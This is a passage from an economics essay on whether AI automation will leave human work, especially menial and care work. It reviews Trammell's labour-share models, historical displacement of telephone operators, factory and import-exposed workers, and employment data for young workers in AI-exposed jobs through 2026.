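Korinek and Juelfs call this kind of work "nostalgic jobs", meaning jobs for which buyers hire humans only because they are human, even though machines could do the work better and more cheaply. They argue that such jobs can keep wages above subsistence only if three conditions hold for enough of them. Buyers must be able to tell a human from a machine, they must still prefer the human when the machine is as good or better, and people must have enough income to pay for one another's services.

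Imas and Graelin Mandel ran experiments that bear on whether buyers prefer work done by humans. They asked people to bid for art prints and varied what they told them about who made the prints and how many copies existed. Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that participants paid real money, and that each saw only one version of the offer, with an edition of either one print or 500. In the essay, he reports that being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-made one. In the interview, he said that edition size made no difference to the AI print. The two accounts don't quite agree, but in both, exclusivity adds much less value to an AI-made print than to a human-made one.

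Imas explains this by people's wish to have what others want and cannot get, which is close to Keynes's relative needs. In *Mimetic Dominance and the Economics of Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2020) model how this wish makes a good more valuable. In their experiments, according to the essay, people offered roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that others, picked at random, would not be able to buy it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off.

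A human-made print lost much of its value when there were 500 copies, which suggests that buyers were paying for uniqueness as well as human work. The finding is only partly encouraging for cleaners, because a clean hotel room is the same for every guest. A carer's hour with a patient is more like the single print, since no one else gets that hour, so Imas may be right to extend the finding to care, though he and Mandel tested prints, not care.

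Other studies also find that people think less of a work when they believe a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which the same painting was rated lower for beauty and worth when labelled as AI-made than when labelled as human-made, sometimes even though participants admitted they could not tell the works apart. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work.

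People often say they would pay more than they actually do. Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), gave 654 participants a short story labelled as written by either a human or AI. Readers rated the AI-labelled story lower, but they were willing to pay and work just as much to finish it. Results from a real market are even less encouraging for human-made work. Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam studied an online marketplace that let AI images compete with human ones, as Stanford Graduate School of Business describes. According to the summary of Goldberg's talk in the Ryan Institute AI & Innovation Speaker Series (2026), AI enlarged the market and improved quality but substantially crowded out work made without it.

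The condition that buyers can tell human work from machine work is already failing for images. In experiments described by Columbia Business School, participants generally could not pick out AI art, and they valued human work more only when it was labeled as human. According to the full title of *Beauty Is Human*, when people love AI-generated art, they think a human made it. Korinek and Juelfs imagine a robot priest that makes small deliberate mistakes so that no one suspects it is a robot. Trustworthy labels might solve the problem, and Imas lists certifying provenance among the jobs he expects to grow.

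Korinek and Juelfs also doubt that people will go on preferring humans once machines are clearly better. Their examples are a judge without human biases and a car that kills far fewer people than human drivers do. They write that it would seem "brutish" to insist on worse and less efficient human service. This seems right for judges and drivers, whose mistakes hurt other people, but much less persuasive for singers or nursery teachers.

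### A model in which limited wants save work

Suppose that people do prefer humans for some things, if only mildly. The economist Philip Trammell shows in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, that even this could keep most income in the hands of workers. He lets a person's satisfaction be

*u* = 10(1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*),

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human-made goods at most 1. People can live well without any human-made goods at all.

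Shoppers divide their money so that the last dollar spent on each kind of good adds the same satisfaction. Prices are therefore proportional to what one more unit adds, which is 10e^−*K* for machine-made goods and e^−*L* for human-made ones. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives the spending on each kind of good, and the labour share is the fraction of total spending that goes on human-made goods. The number of people is limited, so *L* stays at 1 while the number of machines grows.

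| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Price of one, if a human-made good costs $1 | Spending on them per $1 spent on human-made goods | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | 9% |
| 5 | 18 cents | 92 cents | 52% |
| 10 | 0.1 cents | 1 cent | 99% |

When the output of machine-made goods rises tenfold, the money they bring in falls to about a thousandth of what it was. People already have almost all the satisfaction these goods can give them, so machines end up producing nearly everything while their goods bring in almost no income. Nearly all income then goes to people who sing, play football or do something else that buyers want from a human.

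Work survives in Trammell's model because wants for machine-made goods are limited, contrary to the view that unlimited wants protect jobs. Suppose instead that satisfaction from these goods grew as 10 ln *K*, which has no ceiling. One more unit would add 10/*K* to satisfaction, so total spending on machine-made goods would be constant, and the labour share would stay at about 3.5% however many machines there were. If satisfaction grew faster, as 10√*K*, the labour share would fall from about 7% at *K* = 1 to below 1% at *K* = 100.

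People who say that wants have no limit therefore need to say what the wants are for. George celebrates the endless demand for better software, medicine and robots, but if machines supply all of these, endless demand for them draws money away from human work. Workers would be helped if people soon had all the machine-made goods they wanted but went on wanting human ones. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, proves a similar result for any good in fixed supply, such as land. Automation raises the income of the fixed good's owners if and only if total spending on the automated good falls. A lower price is not enough, because people may buy so much more that they spend as much as before.

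### What else the money could go to

Trammell thinks the labour share will probably fall towards zero in the long run, rather than rise to 99%, for several reasons that his simple formula leaves out. He takes no position on whether wages would fall too.

One reason is that other things besides human labour are scarce, including beaches, historical artefacts, minerals, uncrowded roads and patented goods. In the United States, mining alone makes up 1.2% of national income, against 1.1% for all of arts, entertainment and recreation, where wages come to less than 0.6% of national income. This argument weakens Trammell's result without overturning it. If his formula includes a third good, such as seaside land, that is as scarce as human-made goods and that people like just as much, labour and land each end up with half of income as machine-made goods multiply. For labour's share to approach zero,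 people would have to want land, or something else scarce, ever more strongly relative to human-made goods.

Some goods are useful mainly for beating other people. If two companies in a lawsuit both go from buying 100 hours of an AI lawyer's work to buying 200, neither improves its odds, but neither dares to cut back. Spending on such contests need not fall as the goods get cheaper. In what Trammell considers the natural central case, contests keep their share of spending, which stops the labour share from reaching 100% but does not drive it to zero. In a war that the bigger spender is almost certain to win, military spending could take an ever-growing share.

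Contests for status matter more to the argument, because Keynes thought relative needs, the desire to outdo other people, might never end. Rich people can compete by hiring private chefs and wearing handmade suits, which employs people, but they can also compete by owning rocket companies or topping a list of billionaires. Trammell expects wealth to build up among those who like to compete by investing, since the others spend theirs. He argues that once machines can build machines, two people competing to own the most capital could in principle push labour's share of income to zero. Insatiable relative needs therefore do not guarantee anyone a job.

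Trammell's strongest argument is that machines will make new things. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predicts that people will eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they could want and will spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later people spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors came up with cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Similarly, Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales has fallen from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth now because other companies kept inventing drinks, although many people still love it.

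If the ceiling of 10 in the formula becomes a variable *N*, which new inventions raise, satisfaction from machine-made goods is *N*(1 − e^−*K*/*N*). With *N* = 10 and *K* = 10, the labour share is 9%. If *K* rises to 100 and there are no new inventions, the labour share rises to 99%. If inventions also raise *N* to 100, the share instead falls to 1%. The outcome depends on whether new products keep up with the growing quantity of old ones, and AI would speed up both invention and production.

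The best evidence on this race comes from Joachim Hubmer's 2023 study of the United States, *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, which both Imas and Trammell cite. Hubmer finds that richer households spend a larger part of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce. Growing incomes should therefore have raised the labour share, and so should the falling price of machinery. Yet the labour share fell, because companies kept finding new uses for capital. (Imas points out that changes in national accounting may explain some or all of the fall.)

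Imas answers that the labour share can fall while spending and employment move towards the relational sector. He claims only that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy. He also thinks singers are the wrong example. Care, education, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans, and many other jobs have a part that people want a human to do. For example, a doctor may leave the paperwork to AI and still deliver the diagnosis in person.

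He is right that singers are too narrow a category, and the number of nurses and teachers has not stayed close to zero. But people have needed human nurses and teachers partly because no machine could do the work, so the size of these sectors today doesn't show how much of the demand would remain if a machine could do it well. The habits of today's rich can't settle the question either. In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell observes that nobody could have predicted the spending of an American on $40,000 a year by studying a rich man in medieval England. Both economists want better data. Imas told Patel that researchers would have to ask people what they would pay for each service with and without the human, and that nobody has done this on the necessary scale.

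### The customer's time

Human services also take up the customer's time, which does not grow with wealth. Most people would refuse to watch most films even if someone paid them a little, because they have better things to do. Trammell expects people to turn down human services for the same reason once machines offer better ways to spend an evening. He thinks rich people who prefer a driverless taxi would not take one with a driver even if it were free.

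He captures this with a second formula,

*u* = (1 − *L*)·*N*(1 − e^−*K*) + *L*,

where *L* is now the fraction of her time that a person spends on human services, and *N* is the quality of what machines offer. An hour with a human is always worth 1, and an hour with the machines is worth *N*(1 − e^−*K*). If the second number is greater than 1, she wants no human services at any price. Take *N* = 1.5. With *K* = 1, an hour with the machines is worth 0.95, and she prefers to spend all her time with people. With *K* = 2, it is worth 1.30, and she spends none.

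Real people would switch more gradually than the formula implies. It treats every hour with a human as equally good, but most people want some company and would give up the fifth concert of the week long before the first. The formula also does not apply where the human and the machine take the same time, as with a haircut or a bath for a frail old man. The choice then depends again on whether he prefers a human to do it.

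The argument is more troubling for menial work. Cleaning an office at night takes none of the customer's time, so Trammell's objection doesn't apply to it, but for the same reason hardly anyone in the office knows or cares who did it. A barista or a care assistant has some human touch to sell, while a warehouse picker or a night cleaner has almost none, because customers never see them work.

### Who would do the work

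Imas says the most common reply he gets is that not everyone can be an artist. He answers that "You don't need to be Picasso." A worker only has to make the customer feel that someone made the product for them, which many people who do menial work could do. His list includes childcare and hospitality, which already employ large numbers of people without much formal training.

It is still a different job. A cleaner may be shy, speak little of the local language, or have a bad back that prevents her from lifting patients. She may have liked cleaning because she could work alone. Imas's example of art surviving a new technology shows how such people can lose out. *Someday we will all be artists* describes how photography freed painters from copying reality and led to Impressionism and the movements that followed. Many portrait painters, it also mentions, lost their livelihoods, and the Impressionists'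 success did little to help them.

Those who manage the change may find the new work badly paid. Suppose a town spends $20,000 a day on personal care, and 100 carers earn $200 each. If 400 former cleaners and drivers become carers and spending stays the same, each of the 500 carers earns $40 a day, which is exactly what the cleaner needs for food and rent. Spending on care would have to rise fivefold to keep everyone at $200. Imas's theory gives a reason to expect spending to rise, but he does not estimate by how much.

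Even a fivefold rise would not help much if most of the money went to a few stars. If the town spent $100,000 a day on human services, it might support 500 people on $200 each, or one famous singer on about $80,000 and 499 others on $40. The labour share is the same either way. Trammell warns that labour could keep a respectable share of income only because of a few top entertainers, while typical pay shrinks as a fraction of the economy. The risk is greatest in performance, since one singer can fill a stadium and sell recordings to millions. A carer can look after only a few people at a time, so care is unlikely to produce superstars, but its workers face the crowding problem instead.

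Korinek and Juelfs's remaining condition, that people have enough income to buy human services, is the most relevant to a basic income. If automation moves most income to the owners of machines, the demand for carers and tutors depends on what those owners want, and a few thousand rich families need only a limited number of tutors. People without wages may badly want a human carer for their parents but be unable to pay one. A basic income would let them hire one another, so some of the jobs that critics expect to make a basic income unnecessary might depend on people having one.

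## The historical record: workers whose jobs were mechanised

Two centuries of mechanisation in the United States have not reduced the total amount of paid work for long, but many of the people whose jobs disappeared did badly. Critics of the argument for a basic income usually cite total employment. However, the argument's weaker premise, that some people will find no job, depends on what happened to the displaced workers.

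### The jobs that replaced farm work

The move off the farms, where Imas's argument begins, freed labour and left households more to spend on things other than food. Food took more than 40% of Americans' disposable income in the late nineteenth century, and Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz (2024), in *Why AI will not lead to a world without work*, put the current figure at about 12%. The two economists, who work for Boston Consulting Group, add that the American economy has gained 120 million jobs in 80 years. Much of that gain came from population growth, but the economy clearly absorbed the farm workers, or at least their children.

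Many of the later jobs had not existed before. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) traced them through the index that the US Census Bureau uses to classify the occupations people write on their forms. Each edition lists about 35,000 job titles, and the bureau adds a title when enough people report it. It added fingernail technicians in 2000 and solar photovoltaic electricians in 2018. The researchers estimate that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in titles added since 1940.

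The figure is approximate because the bureau does not count how many people hold each title. If 40 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, the method treats 40% of its workers as doing new work. In a test on the 1940 census, for which individual answers survive, the number of workers in new titles rose less than proportionally with the share of new titles, so 60% may be too high. A new title can also describe old work. Restaurants employed sommeliers long before the index listed them in 2010. The Wright brothers better fit the usual meaning of new work, since both gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventor in 1910.

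*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares new work with job losses between 1990 and 2018, using the same data. By 2018 new titles accounted for the equivalent of 32.4 million full-time jobs, almost three times the 11.1 million lost in occupations that shrank. An occupation that grows more slowly than total employment can also be counted as losing jobs. If total employment rises by 30% and an occupation goes from 100,000 workers to 110,000, it has 20,000 fewer than if it had grown at the same rate. Counting such shortfalls raises the losses to 29.6 million, only slightly less than the new work. Neither count separates jobs lost to machines from jobs lost for other reasons.

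The new work has also moved away from the people who most needed it. Autor and colleagues found that between 1940 and 1980 much of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980 most of it has been in well-paid professions, followed by low-paid services. For people who never went to college, new jobs in low-paid personal and health services have made up for most of the decline in new middle-paid work.

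To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents with descriptions of occupations. Some patents resemble the tasks workers do, such as a patent on automatic mail processing for mail handlers. Others resemble what an occupation supplies, such as a patent on strengthening fingernails for beauticians. Inventions of the second kind led to new job titles and more employment in the occupation, while those of the first kind reduced employment and produced no new titles. Since 1980, the job losses from the first kind seem to have grown without a matching growth in the gains from the second, though the researchers warn that their measures are too crude to settle this. This evidence suggests that a machine that replaces cleaners is unlikely to create their next jobs itself, and that those jobs depend on other inventions or on changes in demand, such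 as an ageing population's need for care.

### Cloth, steel and cars

Machines sometimes create jobs in the industry that adopts them. In the nineteenth century, American cotton workers became nearly thirty times as productive, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills needed more workers. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found that jobs in steel and car manufacturing also increased, then declined over a long period. Production jobs in one large branch of textiles fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, and in primary steel from over 500,000 to 100,000. Foreign competition explains some of the later losses, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

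His explanation is that people value some uses of a good more than others. A household will pay a great deal for its first set of clothes, less for a second and less again for curtains. When cloth is expensive, households can't afford most of these uses, so a lower price leads to many new purchases. Once cloth is cheap enough for all of them, a further price cut increases purchases very little.

Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Bessen's rough estimates are:

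| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

If better looms let each worker make 1% more cloth and competition cuts the price by 1%, the 1810 elasticity implies that sales rise by about 2.1% and the mills need about 1.1% more workers. With the 1995 elasticity, sales hardly change and the mills need about 1% fewer workers. Employment rises only when the elasticity is above one. When it is well above one, faster automation creates jobs faster, provided that people still do part of the work.

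So human wants can be unlimited even if the want for any particular good is limited. People who had enough cloth went on to want cars, and employment in car factories peaked nearly a century after employment in textiles. The later decline in car employment fits George's remark that few households need a third car. The weavers did not necessarily get the car jobs, which might be in another state or might not open until a weaver had retired. Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2019) similarly argues that automation may not cause mass unemployment but may still force workers into disruptive moves to new industries and occupations.

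### What happened to the telephone operators

The best evidence on displaced workers themselves comes from telephone exchanges. In 1920 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, was the country's largest employer. Its operators, nearly all young white women born in the United States, connected each call by plugging wires into a board. Over the next two decades AT&T installed mechanical switches and dial telephones across more than half of the network.

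Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date each city's switch to dial telephones. They concentrated on 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. The timing depended partly on local managers' decisions. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, didn't get them until 1939. Comparing cities like these separates the effect of the machine from other changes in young women's work. Operators often changed their names on marriage, so the researchers followed them by linking census records through family trees that genealogists had posted online.

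The number of young telephone operators in a city fell by 50% to 80% as soon as dial telephones arrived.

The switch to dial service harmed women already working as operators. Ten years later, those in cities with dial service were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than those in cities without it, which cut the share who stayed in the job by roughly a third. Few had moved to other work in the telephone industry. Operators aged 26 or over were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, and those still in work were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less. These averages include many women who would have left anyway to marry or raise children, so the harm to women who wanted a career on the switchboard was probably much greater. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that a year later the telephone company had rehired 18 and other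 employers had hired 33, leaving 27 without a job.

Younger women who reached working age after the change did much better. Their employment rate was within about a percentage point of what it would have been without dial telephones. More of them became typists and secretaries, which paid about as well as telephone operating, or waitresses, which paid less. The waitressing jobs went mainly to the youngest, aged 16 to 20. There was no sign that wages fell, though the data could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

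Feigenbaum and Gross think this recovery happened because employers found new work for young women who would otherwise have been switchboard operators. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Doctors, for instance, might hire stenographers to take notes on their patients. The usual account, in which people spend the savings from automation on other things and so create jobs, does not explain the recovery. Telephone users had no savings to spend, because AT&T typically raised its rates when it introduced dialling, and the new system saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year.

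Employment did fall after the change in cities where the Great Depression had hit hardest. Heavily industrial towns also adjusted less well, perhaps because their factories mostly hired men. Mechanical switching removed about 2% of young women's jobs while the wider economy was quickly creating office work. Young women would have found it much harder to get other work if the machines had removed a fifth of their jobs, or had done the typing as well.

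The operators' case supports both sides of the argument about basic income. Total employment held up, as the critics would expect. But the labour market's recovery, which helped the next generation, did little for an operator who was 30 in 1925, and the weaker premise is about workers like her.

### Industrial robots

Modern studies of robots find that similar workers lose out, but disagree about the overall effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared American commuting zones, which are areas within which people travel to work. Zones with more of the industries in which robots were spreading had followed the same path as the rest before 1990. *Robots and Jobs* finds that one more robot per thousand workers cuts the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

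In a town where 6,000 of the 10,000 adults work, one robot per thousand workers means six robots, and a fall of 0.2 percentage points in the share of adults in work means 20 fewer people employed, or about three per robot. The loss is greater in the area where a firm installs the robots, at about six workers per robot, partly because other areas share the benefit of cheaper goods. MIT Sloan reports a national total of about 400,000 lost jobs, which is small for the country as a whole but serious for the towns concerned.

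Other researchers have disputed how far the finding extends. Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, studied the same kind of areas between 2005 and 2016 and found that robots reduced employment in the earlier years but increased it in the later ones, a reversal that came mainly from the car industry. *Robots and wages* (2025), a statistical summary of 2,468 estimates from 55 papers, puts the average effect on wages close to zero. It also finds signs that studies of the United States are more likely to report negative results, so the American estimates may overstate the harm. In Germany, robots eliminated manufacturing jobs, but growth in other local work made up for the losses.

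Some workers can lose a good deal even when the average effect is near zero. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, followed 333,000 people who had worked in Dutch industry between 2009 and 2020. When a firm adopted robots, wages fell by about 5.4% for workers whose tasks robots could do, such as routine manual work, and rose by about 3.4% for their colleagues. Part of the gap arose because firms that bought robots already employed more capable people in the other jobs. Comparing each worker's pay with their own earlier pay reduces the loss to 1% and the gain to 1.5%. The workers whose tasks robots could do also worked fewer hours and were less likely to stay employed.

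The Dutch data help to explain why studies disagree. Firms that bought robots produced about 15% more and employed about 4% more people than similar firms that did not, while their competitors cut jobs. A researcher who looks only at the firms with robots will conclude that robots create employment, because this leaves out the workers at firms that did not buy them and lost customers.

### Chinese imports and men without degrees

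A furniture worker in North Carolina can lose a job to cheaper Chinese goods much as to a machine. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American areas by how much their industries competed with Chinese imports, and attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to those imports. A later paper they wrote with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price estimated that the competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. That is several times the estimated job losses from robots.

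Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu replied in *US Exports and Employment* (2019) that growing American exports had created enough jobs to offset most of the losses. Even if so, the export jobs may not have gone to the same towns. The import shock also held back new kinds of work. Autor and colleagues found that new job titles appeared more slowly in the occupations most exposed to it, even when compared with occupations that shrank equally. The furniture workers' successors had to wait for the kind of growing demand for labour that had helped the telephone operators' successors.

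The eventual recovery resembled that of the telephone towns. In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two co-authors followed individual workers up to 2019. The number of jobs in the affected areas more than recovered after 2010, but the new jobs were mostly in lower-paid services such as health care, shops and restaurants, and went largely to young people and immigrants. The former factory workers mostly stayed in the area and never fully regained their earnings, though most remained in the labour market. Some turned to disability benefits, and relatively few went through government retraining.

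American men with little schooling were leaving the labour force long before robots or Chinese imports became important. President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers reported in 2016 that 97% of men aged 25 to 54 with no more than a high-school education were working or looking for work in 1964, compared with 83% in 2015. Among male college graduates, the share fell only from 98% to 94%. The unemployment rate doesn't reflect this decline, because people who aren't looking for a job don't count as unemployed. It can therefore be low even when one in six low-educated men is outside the labour force.

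It is uncertain how much of this is due to automation. The council thought that falling demand for less-skilled workers explained a large part of it, and that machines, imports, weaker unions or all three can reduce that demand. In *Explaining the Decline in the U.S. Employment-to-Population Ratio* (2020), Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney reviewed the evidence for the years after 1999 and named Chinese imports and robots as the most important causes they could identify, with disability benefits playing a smaller part. Robots alone cannot explain a fall of 14 percentage points that began in the 1960s. Software and older kinds of machinery may account for more of it, but they are much harder to count or to link to particular lost jobs.

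These men are probably the closest historical match to the weaker premise, that work disappears for a minority while the economy grows. Some of them are ill, in prison, or living on a partner's income by choice, so it would be wrong to assume that machines put all of them out of work.

### Leontief's horses

The economist Wassily Leontief thought that machines might replace human workers as they had replaced horses. According to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, the United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, six times as many as in 1840. By 1960, after cars and tractors had spread, it had three million. The magazine *Commonweal* gives figures of about 20 million in 1915 and 4.5 million in 1959.

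Before horse numbers collapsed, the historical record supported optimism about demand for horses. The forum post *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that the number of horses per person in England and later the United States held steady or rose over the 600 years before 1900. Railways replaced stagecoaches but increased the economy's need for horses, because goods still had to get to and from the station. A prediction in 1850 that horses would soon become obsolete would have been wrong for the same reasons that predictions of mass unemployment have been wrong.

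Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, also pointed out that output per horse rose in the decades when tractors were replacing horses. Suppose a district harvests 1,000 tonnes of grain a year and its farmers cut their horses from 100 to 10 as they buy tractors. The harvest per horse rises from 10 tonnes to 100, even though the farmers need fewer horses. Likewise, rising output per worker is not evidence that an industry still needs its workers.

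Horses are most comparable to human workers in their cost of upkeep. The equivalent of a horse's wage is its feed and stabling, and once a tractor could do the work for less, farmers had no reason to keep the horse. Commonweal remarks that cutting the oat ration might have delayed the tractor but would not have stopped it. Korinek and Juelfs describe the horses as having become economically redundant. Cutting people's wages to compete with a robot that costs $20 a day has the same limit, because workers also have to cover their upkeep.

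People differ from horses in ways that make the comparison misleading, though some of these differences help workers only a little. People can retrain, whereas a horse can only pull and carry. This is the main reason farm workers found other jobs and farm horses did not, but retraining helps only while there are other jobs to train for. People also like to deal with other people, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee stress, and the argument for human-intrinsic goods rests on this preference. Finally, people can own things, so a worker with shares in a tractor company would have gained from the tractor, but most people who do menial work have few investments.

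People, unlike horses, can also vote for a share of what the machines produce, which may be the most important difference between them. That share would be income that does not come from a job, so this difference supports something like a basic income. Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz write that even if people did go the way of the horse, the result would be unparalleled prosperity and hardly a dystopia. That is true of the total, but whether the displaced workers share in it depends on who owns the machines and what the voters decide.

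### What no earlier machine could do

Leontief thought that computers had already broken the pattern. In a 1982 passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he argued that earlier machines had replaced muscle but the new ones were taking over the work of the human nervous system, so past experience was no longer a reliable guide. Four decades of job growth followed. His reasoning was sound enough, but he was badly wrong about how soon it would apply. Computers in 1982 could do arithmetic and filing but could not hold a conversation, let alone tidy a room.

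Earlier machines left people plenty of work, and most left some even in the jobs they changed. Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 census to 2010. Some, such as boarding-house keeper, had disappeared because people no longer wanted the service, and others, such as telegraph operator, because the technology they served became obsolete. He found that only the lift operator had disappeared largely because of automation. Automation was extensive over those sixty years, but it nearly always replaced some of an occupation's tasks rather than all of them.

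In Bessen's account of cloth and steel, as in Nieswandt's shoe factory, more sales mean more jobs only while people still do part of the work. Bessen therefore limited his analysis to the next ten or twenty years, when he expected AI to automate only some of the tasks in most occupations. He thought some drivers and warehouse workers might be exceptions in the near term. These are menial jobs, and the argument for a basic income begins with menial workers, so the historical pattern may stop holding for them first.

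## Employment data since 2022 and forecasts about AI

AI has not caused mass unemployment so far. The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers find fewer openings in entry-level office jobs for young people, but they disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Most menial work has not been affected by AI.

### What a 4% unemployment rate leaves out

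The unemployment rate is the number of people looking for work divided by the number who are either working or looking. It can therefore fall even when nobody finds a job. If 95 people in a village have jobs and five are looking, the rate is 5%. If one of the five stops looking, the rate drops to about 4%, because four people out of 99 are now looking.

Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that American employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell by a tenth of a percentage point, because the labour force (everyone working or looking for work) shrank by about 178,000 people. Over the year it shrank by a million.

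People also leave the labour force to retire or study, so automation does not explain the whole million. Economists disagree about the figures. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought them very strong, since most people who want a job already have one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union thought them shockingly weak and described a "low hire, low fire" economy. Both may be right, because when firms rarely hire or fire, people with jobs are secure but job seekers struggle to find work.

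The employment rate, the share of the population with a job, is a better guide here than the unemployment rate, which can fall when people stop looking for work. In Canada the employment rate stayed at 60.5% in November while unemployment fell from 6.7% to 6.4%, according to Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026). These figures imply that the share of Canadians in the labour force slipped from about 64.8% to 64.6%, so more of the fall in unemployment seems to have come from people leaving the labour force than from people finding work.

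### Fewer first jobs in offices

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from ADP, a large American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by how far language models could take over their tasks. An AI-exposed job is one with many tasks that current AI systems can do or speed up.

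The researchers estimate that in June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the other three fifths. Since November 2022 it had fallen by 11% in the exposed occupations and risen by 10% in the others. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

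Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young workers left or lost jobs exposed to AI less often than before, but the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs still falls if firms don't replace those who turn 26. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed jobs.

When telephone exchanges were automated, the women already working at the switchboards were left worse off, while the next generation found other work. The pattern is almost the reverse in today's jobs exposed to AI, where existing workers are keeping their jobs but people trying to enter those occupations are not being hired.

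The researchers also used Anthropic's records of conversations with its model Claude to study how people use AI. Employment of the youngest workers fell in occupations where people mainly hand tasks to Claude. Where people mainly use it as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. One possible reason is that AI is good at what textbooks teach, which is much of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn from years of practice.

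### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways, some of which could produce the same gap. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study came out.

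Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows the difference in employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| What the comparison holds constant | Shortfall in the most exposed jobs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
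| Scope for remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference in this test. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. Leaving out computer occupations does not change the result either, which counts against over-hiring by technology firms as the main cause.

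Holding education constant makes a much larger difference, halving the gap. With all three factors held constant, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. The pandemic may have damaged recent graduates' schooling, which would hurt their prospects with or without AI. But if AI takes over the tasks that graduates learn to do, holding education constant removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. The data cannot separate these two possibilities, so the true figure could be near either end of the range.

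Jobs exposed to AI had also boomed in the pandemic. Young people's employment in them, relative to the least exposed jobs, rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, which was over by late 2022, but the other 17 must have another cause.

There is more reason to doubt that the finding holds for the whole country. The sample has few firms with fewer than ten employees and too few shops, hotels and restaurants. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap grew by about 2 points in a national Census Bureau survey, and may not have grown at all, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to a change in how the bureau weights its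 survey. The national comparison stops before the most recent widening of the gap. Even so, 19% is probably too high for the whole country.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes a similar decline among software developers and customer service staff in Sweden. But in a 2026 study of online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler find that the link with AI weakens considerably once they account for remote work.

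### France and Canada

France has better records of who joins and leaves a firm. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that France's central bank published in October 2026, analysed hiring and departures among 21- to 29-year-olds. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires in March 2026 were 28% lower than in November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and 7.5% lower in the least exposed. The drop in the most exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year.

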